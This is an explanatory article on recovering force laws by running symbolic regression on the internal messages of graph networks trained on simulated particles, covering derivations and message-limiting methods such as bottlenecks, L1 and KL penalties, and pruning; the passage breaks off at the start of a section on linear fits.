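# Symbolic regression on the internal messages of graph network simulators

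## Graph networks, simulated particles and the search for formulas

A graph network is a neural network for data that consist of objects and the relations between them. It treats each object as a node, computes a vector called a message for every connected pair, adds up the messages that arrive at each node, and uses the sum to make a prediction for that node. Researchers train such networks to simulate moving particles by predicting each particle's acceleration from the present state of all the particles. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, found that in some trained networks the messages are very nearly linear transformations of the true forces, although training never used the forces. A program that searches through algebraic formulas could then turn those messages into a readable force law.

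Other networks, trained on the same data and about as accurate, had messages with almost no linear relation to the forces. This raises the question of what the finding depends on, and how much of the recovered law comes from the data rather than from the people who designed the network and set up the search.

### One pass through the network

For example, three particles in a plane might each have a state of six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for charge and one for mass. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) gives this state layout in its repeat of the 2020 experiment. Every particle can act on every other, so the graph has six ordered pairs, each with a sender and a receiver.

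To predict the acceleration of particle 1, the network first applies its message function, written $\phi^e$. This function takes the receiver's state and the sender's state, twelve numbers in a row, and returns a message. Particle 1 has two partners, so it receives two messages. The designer chooses how many components a message has, and this message dimension turns out to matter a great deal; both 2 and 100 occur in the experiments. The network then adds the two messages component by component. Finally the node update function, $\phi^v$, takes particle 1's own state together with the summed message and returns two numbers, the predicted acceleration:

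$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}_1 = \phi^v\big(\mathbf{v}_1,\ \phi^e(\mathbf{v}_1,\mathbf{v}_2) + \phi^e(\mathbf{v}_1,\mathbf{v}_3)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ stands for the whole state of particle $i$, not just its velocity.

Both functions are multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. In 2020 each had two hidden layers of 300 units. The network uses the same $\phi^e$ for all six pairs and the same $\phi^v$ for all three particles, so renumbering the particles does not affect the predictions, and adding a fourth particle adds one term to each sum but no new weights. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) defines inductive biases like these as the assumptions a learning algorithm has before it is given any data. The network above has two built in, that particles influence each other in pairs and that these influences are summed, which already cover a fair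 amount of the physics of gravity or electric charge.

### The Newtonian analogy

A calculation in Newtonian mechanics follows the same steps. Suppose particle 1, with mass 2, is at the origin, particle 2, with mass 1, is one unit to the right of particle 1, and particle 3, with mass 4, is two units above particle 1. If the gravitational constant is 1, inverse-square gravity pulls particle 1 to the right with a force of 2 × 1 / 1² = 2 and upwards with a force of 2 × 4 / 2² = 2. These pairwise forces add up to a net force of (2, 2), and dividing by particle 1's mass gives an acceleration of (1, 1). In the network, the message corresponds to the pairwise force, the summed message to the net force, and the node update function to the division by mass.

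A trained network could do this. It could also compute the messages (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the accelerations that each partner causes, and have the node update function output their sum unchanged. Tan and colleagues point out that this arrangement is mathematically equivalent to the first. Or every message could be seven times the force, with a node update function that divides by fourteen instead of two. All three give the same prediction. The basic training objective measures only the mean absolute difference between predicted and true accelerations, so it does not favor a network whose messages are forces.

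Messages with many components allow still more freedom. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network can "cheat" by using the messages to carry the senders' own properties and leaving all the force calculation to the node update function. Such a network could predict well for the number of bodies it trained on but go wrong when another body is added. In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues wrote that their comparison with Newtonian mechanics was only for explanation, since the two learned functions are arbitrary and messages often have far more components than a force. However, they argue that the messages must be linear transformations of the forces under certain conditions, mainly that the messages have the same dimension as the force.

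The analogy also holds only if the network passes messages once, and many practical simulators pass them repeatedly. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, simulated water, sand and a viscous "goop" with thousands of particles, using several rounds of messages between nodes that each held a 128-component vector. After the first round, a node's vector contains information about its neighbours. Later messages are therefore not functions of two particles alone, and there is no single pairwise force to compare them with.

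### The simulated particles

For the main experiments, Cranmer and colleagues generated their own data, so they knew the true force between each pair of particles at every moment. They defined a potential for each pair, a function whose slope gives the force. To get a particle's acceleration, they added up the slopes of its potentials with all the other particles, reversed the sign and divided by the particle's mass. They used six kinds of interaction.

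| Interaction | Potential between particles 1 and 2 | Time step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/r force | $m_1 m_2 \log r$ | 0.005 |
| 1/r² force | $-m_1 m_2 / r$ | 0.001 |
| Charge | $q_1 q_2 / r$ | 0.001 |
| Spring | $(r-1)^2$ | 0.01 |
| Damped spring | $(r-1)^2 + \mathbf{r}_1 \cdot \dot{\mathbf{r}}_1 / n$ | 0.02 |
| Discontinuous | 0 if $r < 2$, otherwise $(r-1)^2$ | 0.01 |

In the table, $m$ is mass, $q$ is charge and $n$ is the number of particles. The distance $r$ has 0.01 added to it to keep the potentials finite when two particles meet. $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the position of particle 1, and the same symbol with a dot is its velocity. The 1/r² force is ordinary gravity without its constant, and the 1/r force is like gravity but weakens more slowly with distance. The springs connect every pair of particles and have a rest length of about 1. In the damped version, the gradient of the extra term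 is a drag proportional to the particle's velocity, and dividing by $n$ keeps the total drag roughly the same for four bodies as for eight.

The published description of the discontinuous case is inconsistent. The main text gives an attraction of size r² beyond a distance of 2, but the appendix gives the potential in the table, whose slope is 2(r − 1). At a distance of 3, the attraction is 9 according to the main text and 4 according to the appendix. The formula the search later recovered for this case has the r² form.

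Each run starts from random conditions, with every component of position and velocity drawn from a standard normal distribution and every charge set to −1 or 1. Masses come from a log-normal distribution, which puts about two thirds of them between 0.37 and 2.7. All quantities are unitless. The simulations have four or eight bodies in two or three dimensions, and a dataset holds 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The time step depends on the force, so a run covers one unit of time under the 1/r² force and twenty for damped springs. In 2026, Tan and colleagues used the same code to make a dataset of the same size with four bodies in two dimensions. They report one million samples after keeping every fifth step, but keeping every fifth step would leave two million.

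Each snapshot becomes a separate graph in which every particle connects to every other. During training, the network predicts each particle's acceleration at that instant, so it never has to follow a trajectory. Four particles produce 12 messages per snapshot, and eight produce 56.

These conditions are very favourable. The accelerations are exact up to the precision of the simulation, the network receives every mass and charge as an input, no unseen body disturbs the system, and every influence except the drag term is a sum over pairs. Researchers can use the data to test whether a network's messages match a known force, but not whether the method would work with noisy observations or missing masses, which is a large part of why the later solar system work matters.

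### Why search for a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its coefficients. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. The user supplies a table of inputs and outputs and a set of building blocks: the input variables, numerical constants, and operators such as addition, division or the exponential. A program combines these into candidate formulas, measures how well each one fits, and favours those that are both accurate and short. Given masses, distances and gravitational forces, it might start with a constant, then try a formula that decreases with distance, and arrive at $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. It usually returns the best formula found at each level of complexity, and a person or a scoring rule picks one. The idea is decades old; Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, mention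 early programs such as BACON and FAHRENHEIT. The search is difficult because the number of candidates grows so quickly with length. Lemos and colleagues note that $M$ symbols make $M^L$ strings of length $L$, so ten symbols allow a trillion strings of length twelve.

That growth is the reason for putting a neural network between the data and the formula search. In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues also tried searching directly, giving the symbolic regression program *eureqa* the features of every particle in a six-body system under a 1/r² force. The search converged on a meaningless formula for the acceleration of particle 2, which used coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but no masses and not the position of particle 2 itself. A trained graph network splits the problem into two functions that can be searched separately. If each function had a billion candidate formulas, a joint search would have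 to cover 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches would cover two billion candidates in total.

A formula is useful even though the network already predicts accelerations well, partly because nobody can read the network's weights or compare them with an existing theory. With 100 message components and the layer widths used in 2020, there are roughly a quarter of a million weights. Lemos and colleagues make this point and add that the right formula holds at any scale, whereas a network is accurate only where its inputs resemble the training data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) also stress that a readable model helps scientists find errors, because they can check whether a prediction rests on a meaningful pattern or on an artefact of the data.

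A model can also predict well without having learned the right law. Tan and colleagues cite Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, on planetary motion. The transformers predicted accurately, yet symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's. Still, a formula is an improvement only if a short one exists. Tan and colleagues concede that when a network component computes something very complicated, symbolic regression may fail to approximate it accurately over its whole range.

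### From interaction networks to the 2026 repeat

The graph network architecture predates the attempt to interpret its internal messages. In *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) built a network that applies one function to relations, sums the resulting effects, and applies a second function to objects. They trained it on simulated gravitating bodies, bouncing balls, and strings that fall onto a rigid obstacle. They trained the gravity model on six bodies and tested it on three, six and twelve. Each effect was a vector of 50 numbers, although the simulated world was two-dimensional, and they judged the model by its predictions, not by whether those vectors matched forces. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) then set out the general framework from which the graph network takes its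 name.

Cranmer and colleagues first studied the messages themselves in 2019. They set the message dimension equal to the number of spatial dimensions and found that the messages lined up with linear combinations of the force components. In the abstract they describe recovering Newton's law of gravitation, but the only fitted formula they print is for a 1/r force in two dimensions. The 2020 work extended this to the six interactions above. It also added training penalties for cases where the right message dimension is unknown, a version that learns energies instead of forces, and an application to halos, the gravitationally bound clumps of dark matter in cosmological simulations.

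In 2022, Lemos and colleagues extended this work to real observations. They built Newton's second and third laws of motion into a graph network and trained it on 30 years of orbital data for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They recovered the form of Newton's law of gravitation while also estimating the masses. Work on real data is still uncommon in the wider field. Jespersen finds that, outside instrumentation, only one in six astrophysics articles using graph neural networks applies them to real data rather than just to simulations.

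*A universal equation to predict $\Omega_m$ from halo and galaxy catalogues* (Shao, de Santi and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to simulated cosmology again, this time to estimate $\Omega_m$, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter. It fitted equations to the parts of a graph network that estimates $\Omega_m$ from the positions and speeds of halos. The network was accurate to about 6%, and the equations did about as well.

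The replication by Tan and colleagues followed in February 2026. It covers four of the original interactions in two dimensions and adds pruning, which during training switches off the message components that vary least. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) applies the general idea to materials science and chemistry, compressing trained graph models into formulas over the input features.

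## Why messages should be linear transformations of forces

The training objective allows any split of the calculation between the two functions that predicts the right accelerations. Under certain conditions, though, only a narrow family of messages can always give the right accelerations. Cranmer and colleagues sketched an argument for this in 2019, which they called "non-rigorous", and gave a second version in 2020. Tan and colleagues restated it in 2026. All three versions use the same steps to argue that, if a message has as many components as the force, each message component is a weighted sum of the components of the force between the same two particles.

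### The derivation

Take one receiving particle $i$ and hold its state $\mathbf{v}_i$ fixed. Let $\mathbf{f}_k$ be the force that sender $k$ exerts on it, and $\mathbf{e}_k$ the message for that pair. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, and ignore mass for now, so that acceleration and force are the same thing. Forces add, so the network's output must equal the sum of the forces:

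$$\phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i, \sum_k \mathbf{e}_k\Big) = \sum_k \mathbf{f}_k$$

"Any number of bodies" includes the case of a single sender, where each sum has only one term:

$$\phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{e}_k) = \mathbf{f}_k$$

This holds for every sender, so we can substitute it for each force in the first equation:

$$\phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i, \sum_k \mathbf{e}_k\Big) = \sum_k \phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{e}_k)$$

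Applying the node update function to the summed message gives the same result as applying it to each message and adding the outputs. All three papers conclude directly from this that the function is linear in the summed message, but they omit a step. If the function respects addition, doubling the input doubles the output, halving the input halves it, and the same goes for every fraction. A neural network computes a continuous function, so the same scaling must hold for all the numbers between the fractions. For a given receiver, the node update function therefore multiplies the summed message by some matrix $A$.

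With one sender this gives $\mathbf{f}_k = A\,\mathbf{e}_k$, and if $A$ has an inverse,

$$\mathbf{e}_k = A^{-1}\,\mathbf{f}_k$$

The 2020 and 2026 versions state that the inverse exists when the message has the same dimension as the output. Equal dimension alone does not guarantee an inverse, because a 2×2 matrix can map the whole plane onto a line. But the forces on a particle in these simulations point in all directions, and such a matrix cannot produce them all. So a network that predicts perfectly must have an invertible $A$.

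This derivation uses only one property of forces, that they add, so Cranmer and colleagues state the hypothesis for forces "or equivalent underlying summed function".

### An example with two senders

In the earlier example, particle 2 pulls particle 1 to the right with a force of (2, 0), and particle 3 pulls it upwards with a force of (0, 2). Suppose the message function multiplies every force by the matrix on the left, and the node update function multiplies the summed message by its inverse, on the right:

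$$A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The messages are then (4, 2) and (2, 2), which add up to (6, 4). Multiplying the sum by $A$ gives (6 − 4, −6 + 8) = (2, 2), the correct net force. It would be hard to guess from the messages alone that the two forces are equally strong and at right angles. The derivation permits any invertible matrix, and this one stretches and skews the plane, although Cranmer and colleagues, in their main text, describe such messages as "rotations" of the true vectors.

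A network whose message function cubes each force component and whose node update function takes cube roots is exact with one sender, but it can fail with two. If particle 3 sits two units to the right of particle 1, it also pulls with a force of (2, 0), so the net force is 4 to the right. The first components of the two messages are each 8 and add up to 16. The network then outputs the cube root of 16, about 2.5, while the matrix version gives the correct value of 4.

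### What a fixed number of bodies allows

The gravity-like simulations of 2019 had six bodies, and the later ones had four or eight, so no network in these experiments trained on "any number of bodies". In a four-body system, every particle always receives three messages, so training never tests the one-sender equation that the rest of the derivation depends on.

This still allows an added constant. Adding (1, 0) to both messages in the matrix example gives (5, 2) and (3, 2), which sum to (8, 4). If the node update function subtracts (2, 0) before multiplying by $A$, the prediction is still perfect. The prediction fails only when the number of bodies changes. A new particle too far away to exert a force would still send the message (1, 0), which the node update function would turn into a spurious force of (1, −1).

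The constant can also differ between receivers, because the message function and the node update function both take the receiver's state as an input. For example, each message might contain the receiver's velocity, and a node update function that always gets three messages could subtract that velocity three times. In the damped spring simulations, the drag depends only on the receiver's own velocity, so the network can compute it in the messages, in the node update function, or partly in each.

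Most of the result still holds when the number of bodies is fixed, though none of the three papers works out how much. If the receiver is fixed and the state of just one sender changes, so that its message changes by $\mathbf{d}$ and its force by $\mathbf{g}$, then the net force must change by $\mathbf{g}$ regardless of the other senders' states. A shift of $\mathbf{d}$ in the summed message must therefore shift the output by $\mathbf{g}$ from any starting point. If the messages have as many components as the force, and cover a region of the plane or of space, the only continuous functions with this property are linear functions plus a constant. So each message is still a linear transformation of the force, plus a constant that may depend on the receiver.

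This argument applies only when a body receives messages from at least two senders. Two-body data would hardly constrain the messages, because each body receives only one and there is nothing to add up. The cubing network would be exact on every sample.

Trained networks seem to have such constants. In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues included a free constant in the formulas they expected to find. A spring formula that Tan and colleagues recovered ends in +0.032, though a constant that small could also be an error in the fit.

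The argument also assumes that one sender can change while the others stay fixed, which depends on the data. *Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion* (2026) contains a lemma about a similar problem, recovering the force laws between connected agents from their trajectories. Two sets of laws produce the same total force on every agent exactly when the difference between them cancels in the aggregation for all the states observed. More differences can cancel when the observed states vary less. For example, if the total momentum were zero in every sample, the senders' momenta would add up to minus the receiver's momentum. Each message could then include its sender's momentum, which is unrelated to the force, and the node update function could remove the total. The random starting velocities in the simulations prevent this, but data recorded relative to the system's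 centre of mass would allow it.

Perfect accuracy is another condition that no trained network meets, but small errors need not ruin the result. If a network's error is never more than $\varepsilon$, whether one or two senders are present, then the output for the sum of two messages differs from the sum of the two separate outputs by at most $3\varepsilon$. A theorem Donald Hyers proved in 1941 then guarantees that there is an exactly additive function within $3\varepsilon$ of the node update function. But the theorem requires that bound to hold for all possible inputs, and training only reduces the average error on states like those in the training data.

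### Where the receiver's mass goes

The matrix $A$ is specific to one receiver state, so another receiver can have a different matrix. Cranmer and colleagues say this in passing when they call the node update function a linear transformation "conditioned on" $\mathbf{v}_i$. For instance, a network could rotate its messages by an angle that depends on the receiver's position and undo the rotation in the node update function. The messages to each receiver would then be exact linear transformations of the forces, yet a single linear fit across all receivers could show almost no relation. In practice such single fits are often nearly perfect, so many trained networks must use roughly the same matrix for every receiver, which the derivation does not explain.

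Mass is the most important case of this. The sketch ignores it, but the networks predict accelerations, so somewhere they have to account for the division by the receiver's mass $m_i$. Repeating the derivation with $\mathbf{f}_k / m_i$ in place of $\mathbf{f}_k$ gives

$$\mathbf{e}_k = A(\mathbf{v}_i)^{-1}\,\frac{\mathbf{f}_k}{m_i}$$

where $A(\mathbf{v}_i)$ is the matrix for that receiver. If this matrix contains a factor $1/m_i$, the two masses cancel and the message is a fixed linear transformation of the force. If it does not depend on the receiver, the message is a fixed linear transformation of the acceleration that the sender causes. Both networks predict equally well.

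In the example, particles 1, 2 and 3 have masses 2, 1 and 4. A message that equals the acceleration is half the force when particle 1 is the receiver, the whole force for particle 2 and a quarter of it for particle 3, so no single matrix turns the forces into the messages for all three receivers.

The gravitational force on the receiver, particle 1, is $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, but its acceleration is $m_2 / r^2$ because its own mass cancels. Tan and colleagues recovered formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces that lack $m_1$. They list this as a limitation of the framework and suggest that the messages may be accelerations. The 1/r² formulas from 2020 also contain $m_2$ but not $m_1$, although the search could have used $m_1$. The 2019 formula lacks $m_1$ too, but Cranmer and colleagues gave that search only the sender's mass, so we can't infer anything about the network from the absence.

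For springs and charges, by contrast, the messages are forces. The printed spring formulas from 2020 and 2026 contain no mass, and neither does the charge formula that Tan and colleagues print. The acceleration that a spring causes does depend on the receiver's mass, so the node update function must divide by it. None of the printed message formulas uses $m_1$, perhaps because a function without it is easier to learn. Messages don't leave out every receiver property, however, since the charge formula contains the product $q_1 q_2$, and the node update function could have multiplied by $q_1$ just as well as it divided by $m_1$.

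The ambiguity also affects what "true force" means in comparisons with the messages. Suppose we fit messages proportional to $m_2 / r^2$ to forces proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. With masses drawn from the log-normal distribution in these simulations, and the receiver's mass $m_1$ independent of everything else, the best linear fit would explain $1/e$ of the variance, about 37%. In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues reported fits above 0.99 for bottleneck models under the 1/r² force, and the formulas they printed for such models contain $m_2$ but not $m_1$. Their "true force" was therefore very probably the force per unit of receiver mass. In 2019 they wrote it that way, as $m_2 \hat{r} / r$ for the 1/r case.

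So the formula recovered for gravity gives the acceleration that a body causes. To get Newton's $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, a person has to multiply it by the receiver's mass, using a law of motion that the formula search did not find.

### When messages are larger than forces

Inverting $A$, as above, requires the message to have the same dimension as the force. Suppose the world is two-dimensional and messages have three components. If the network is exact for any number of bodies, $\mathbf{f}_k = A\,\mathbf{e}_k$ still holds, but $A$ is a $2 \times 3$ matrix and has no inverse.

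A made-up network shows what this permits. Let $w$ be any number that the message function computes, for instance from the sender's velocity, and let the message be

$$\mathbf{e}_k = (f_x + w,\ \ f_y + w,\ \ w)$$

The node update function subtracts the third component of the summed message from the other two. If the force (2, 0) comes with $w = 50$ and the force (0, 2) with $w = -30$, the messages are (52, 50, 50) and (−30, −28, −30). They add up to (22, 22, 20), and the subtraction gives (2, 2), the correct net force. This works for any number of senders and any values of $w$. The force is an exact linear function of the message, but two senders that exert the same force can have different messages, so the message is not a function of the force.

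If $w$ varies much more than the forces do, a plot of any message component against the forces will show little except $w$, so the published comparisons would miss the forces in such a network. Cranmer and colleagues tried to express each of the message components that varied most as a linear combination of the force components. The fit was poor for the standard model, which has 100 message components, but this does not prove that the forces are missing from the messages. Checking that would require fitting in the opposite direction, predicting each force component from all 100 message components together.

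In other networks the forces really would be missing. One is the "cheating" network from 2019, whose messages hold copies of the senders' properties. Cranmer and colleagues did not explain how the copies could be recovered after the messages are added together, and simple copies cannot be. For example, suppose a receiver of mass 1 is at the origin of a line and two senders of mass 1 are at positions 1 and 3. Under inverse-square gravity the net force is 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11. If each message is just the sender's position, the sum is 4. Two senders at position 2 would also give a sum of 4, but their net force is 0.5.

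Adding a second component solves the problem. If each message contains the sender's position and its square, the two messages are (1, 1) and (3, 9), and their sum is (4, 10). The product of the two positions is then (4² − 10)/2 = 3. The only two numbers with a sum of 4 and a product of 3 are 1 and 3, so the node update function can recover both positions and compute the net force of 1.11. For two senders of mass 1 on a line, this network always computes the correct net force, even though its messages contain only positions and their squares.

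If a third sender is added at position 2, the summed message becomes (6, 14), and the node update function tries to solve for two numbers with a sum of 6 and a product of 11. No such real numbers exist, because two real numbers that add up to 6 have a product of at most 9. If the messages were forces, the third sender would just add one more term to the sum.

The same trick fits into the networks used in the experiments. With three senders, each described by six numbers, a message only needs to contain those six numbers and all products of two or three of them, with repeats allowed. That takes 83 components, and the standard model has 100. For gravity, only the sender's mass and two coordinates matter, so 19 components are enough. The shift argument does not rule this out, because the summed messages from three senders with six numbers each cover at most an 18-dimensional part of the 100-dimensional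 space. Outside that part, the node update function can take any values without affecting the predictions.

There is no evidence that training produces such an encoding. It would be hard to learn because the node update function would have to solve a system of polynomial equations. In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues found that their networks with larger messages became much less accurate when they added bodies. This led them to suspect a milder version, in which the message function and the node update function each do part of the force calculation.

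They also conceded that a network could in principle use "an elaborate encoding scheme" to send something other than the force, even in a message with no more components than the force. It would have to pack several numbers into one component, for example by storing them in different decimal places. Doing this exactly requires a function with jumps, which a neural network can only approximate with very steep slopes. They thought the message function would more naturally learn the force.

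## Limiting the message, and how well messages then match forces

If a network's messages have as many components as the force, it can hardly predict well unless the messages are linear transformations of the forces. With 100 components, the messages can take many other forms. Researchers have tried four ways to limit messages: choosing a small message size before training, penalising large messages, penalising precise messages, and switching components off during training. These methods require different prior knowledge from the modeller, and their messages match the forces to very different degrees.

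### A message the same size as the force

For a bottleneck model, the modeller sets the message dimension to the number of spatial dimensions $D$, which is 2 or 3:

$$\phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) \in \mathbb{R}^D$$

The training objective stays the same, but the message function has $D$ outputs instead of 100, and the node update function has fewer inputs. With the layer widths used in 2020, this cuts a network for a two-dimensional system from about 247,000 weights to about 188,000. The modeller has to know the dimension of the force, which is easy for particles in space but not when nobody knows how the objects influence each other.

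In 2019, Cranmer and colleagues relied on the bottleneck alone. They ran 100,000 simulations with random masses and starting conditions, each 1,000 time steps long. Three of the four systems had six gravitating bodies, with a 1/r force in the plane, a 1/r² force in the plane, or a 1/r² force in space. The fourth was a string of ten nodes in the plane with fixed ends, where an r² force acted between nodes and gravity acted on the whole string. Both learned functions had three hidden layers of 128 units, and the network predicted the change in each body's velocity over a time step.

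After training, they recorded the messages in 1,000 new simulations of each system and fitted every message component with a weighted sum of the true force components. They plotted the result for the 1/r force and reported similar linear relations for the other systems, but gave no numerical measure of the fit. For the 1/r force they also ran symbolic regression on the first message component and obtained

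$$\phi^e_1 \approx \frac{0.46\, m_2 \Delta y - 1.55\, m_2 \Delta x}{r^2}$$

Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical separations and $m_2$ is the sender's mass. The components of the true force per unit of receiver mass are $m_2 \Delta x / r^2$ and $m_2 \Delta y / r^2$, so the formula is −1.55 times the horizontal component plus 0.46 times the vertical one. For example, if a sender of mass 2 is three units to the right and four units up, its distance is 5, the force components are 0.24 and 0.32, and the message component is about −0.22. The formula search found approximately the same weights as the linear fit, without using the true forces.

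### Larger messages and extra bodies

The 2019 study also tested messages with more or fewer components than the force. Cranmer and colleagues trained these networks on the 1/r² force in space, with either four or six bodies, and then tested them on different numbers of bodies. As the number of bodies grew, accuracy fell sharply in networks with more than three message components and less in those with two or three.

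A message with two components cannot fully represent a force in three dimensions. For any given receiver, the node update function gets only two numbers from the other bodies, so its predictions lie on a two-dimensional surface, while the true accelerations fill a three-dimensional space. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that such a network learns a projection of the forces. It can therefore make fairly good predictions when bodies are added, even though its messages leave out part of the force.

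Cranmer and colleagues suspect that the larger messages failed because of slight "cheating". They may also have failed because additional bodies produce summed messages outside the range seen in training. A node update function that is linear in the summed message can handle this, but one with 100 inputs can go wrong in many more directions, even if the force is present somewhere in the messages. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

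In practice, a modeller who knows the minimum dimension should give the message that size. Otherwise, Cranmer and colleagues suggest making the message smaller and watching the loss, which takes a separate training run for each candidate size.

### A penalty on large messages

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the size by hand. They started with 100 components and added a cost for using them. The full training objective was

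$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_v + \alpha_1 \mathcal{L}_e + \alpha_2 \mathcal{L}_n$$

where $\mathcal{L}_v$ is the mean absolute error of the predicted accelerations and $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the sum of the squared network weights, with the tiny factor $\alpha_2 = 10^{-8}$. The term $\mathcal{L}_e$ depends on the messages, and is zero for the standard and bottleneck models. For the L1 penalty it is

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{1}{N^e} \sum_{k} |\mathbf{e}_k|, \qquad \alpha_1 = 0.01$$

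$N^e$ is the number of messages, and $|\mathbf{e}_k|$ is the sum of the absolute values of message $k$'s components. The messages (4, 2) and (2, 2) from the earlier matrix example have absolute sums of 6 and 4, which average 5, so they would add 0.05 to the objective.

The penalty on a component's absolute value has the same slope at every size, whereas a penalty on squares would weaken as the component approached zero. Training therefore keeps shrinking a component unless enlarging it would lower the prediction error by at least 0.01 per unit of average size. Unused components end up near zero, ideally leaving only as many as the force requires.

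The L1 penalty does not guarantee that the network will remove unneeded message components. A network could divide all its messages by ten and have the node update function multiply them by ten, which would cut the penalty to a tenth without removing any components. Only the small penalty on weights and the limited training time restrict this rescaling. In practice, the messages need not shrink much. In the L1 spring model whose formula Cranmer and colleagues print, the message component is still about three quarters the size of the force component it follows.

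When the overall size of the weights that read the message is fixed, though, the penalty does favour few components. Suppose a message has two components available to carry a force of size 1, and the squares of their reading weights add up to 1. If one component carries the whole force, its weight is 1 and the message is (1, 0), whose absolute values add up to 1. If each component carries half the force, both weights are about 0.71 and the message is about (0.71, 0.71), whose absolute values add up to about 1.41.

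The modeller no longer needs to know the dimension of the force, but has to choose the weight $\alpha_1$. A suitable weight depends on the units, because the penalty competes with an error measured in units of acceleration. Cranmer and colleagues used 0.01 for every force law, although their L1 models' test errors ranged from 0.044 to 52. A suitable weight also depends on how the penalty is averaged. Tan and colleagues, who used the same weight in 2026, define $N^e$ as the total number of parameters in the messages. If that includes the 100 components of each message, their penalty was a hundred times weaker than Cranmer and colleagues' penalty.

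### A penalty on precise messages

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty limits how precise a message can be. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each of the 100 message components, the message function returns a mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of a variance $\sigma^2$, so it has 200 outputs. The network samples each component from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, adds up the messages, and predicts the acceleration from the noisy sum.

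The penalty compares each component's distribution with a standard normal, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{1}{N^e} \sum_k \sum_{j=1}^{100} \frac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{k,j}^2 + \sigma_{k,j}^2 - \log \sigma_{k,j}^2 - 1\right), \qquad \alpha_1 = 1$$

The published formula leaves out the −1. The omission doesn't affect training, but it means an unused component contributes ½ rather than the zero that Cranmer and colleagues give in the text.

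An unused component has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every pair of particles. It outputs pure noise and incurs no penalty, and the node update function has to learn to ignore it. To send information, a component needs means that differ between pairs and noise small enough not to hide those differences. A component with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for instance, incurs a penalty of ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 2.3. Under an L1 penalty, the same component would incur only 0.01.

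The KL penalty doesn't require knowing the dimension of the force either. The modeller chooses the reference distribution and the weight, and Cranmer and colleagues used the standard choices for both from variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress data into noisy codes.

### Pruning

The pruning model of Tan and colleagues also starts with 100 message components, but a schedule determines how many may remain active at each training step. The network regularly computes messages for 10,240 randomly chosen validation points, keeps the components that vary most across these points, and sets the others to zero. In the source code of SymTorch, the software package released with their paper, the cosine schedule they used gives the number of active components at step $t$ as

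$$n(t) = n_0 - \left\lceil (n_0 - n_T)\,\frac{1 - \cos(\pi t / T)}{2} \right\rceil$$

where $n_0$ is the starting number, $n_T$ the target, $T$ the step at which pruning ends, and the brackets round up. Tan and colleagues ended pruning 65% of the way through training. Going from 100 components to 2, the network has 85 left after a quarter of the pruning period, 51 after half and 16 after three quarters. The gradual start gives the remaining components time to take over the work of the ones that disappear.

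Each time, the code ranks all 100 components, including those already switched off, based only on how much their values vary before the mask is applied. A switched-off component can therefore return if it starts to vary more than an active one. The ranking does not account for how strongly the prediction depends on each component.

Pruning in SymTorch automatically selects which message components to keep, but the user must set their final number, $n_T$, just as with a bottleneck. Tan and colleagues nevertheless write that pruning finds the optimal dimension automatically, and that it has an advantage over the bottleneck because the user doesn't need to know the system's dimension in advance.

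In the *Pruning Demo* from SymTorch's documentation, a network learns the function $y = 2.5 x_0^2 - 1.3 \sin x_4$ from 10,000 noisy samples with five inputs. Its first part has 32 outputs, and its second part can only form a weighted sum of them. The user sets a target of 2 active outputs, and the number falls to 18 after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), 11 after 20, 6 after 30, 4 after 40 and 2 after 50. The average training loss keeps falling, from 0.0025 at epoch 10 to 0.0018 at the end, so removing 30 outputs did no harm to the fit.

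The demo's target was two outputs because the function has two terms. But $y$ is a single number, so one output would be enough if it computed $y$. In the fitted formulas, one surviving output is roughly $9x_0^2 - 5\sin x_4$ and the other is roughly its negative. One of the two, after rescaling and adding a constant, accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance in the network's prediction. Pruning kept a redundant output because the user had asked for two. To find how many outputs are needed, the user would have to try smaller targets and see where accuracy suffers, as in the 2019 rule.

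### Linear fits to the true forces

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues compared the standard, bottleneck, L1 and KL models on the same simulated data. For each trained network they selected $D$ message components. In a bottleneck model these are all the components there are. In the standard and L1 models they took the ones with the largest standard deviation, and in the KL model the ones with the largest KL divergence. They then fitted each selected component $e$ with a linear combination of the true force components. In two dimensions, with a constant included, the fit has the form

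$$\hat{e} = a_x f_x + a_y f_y + b, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (e - \hat{e})^2}{\sum (e - \bar{e})^2}$$

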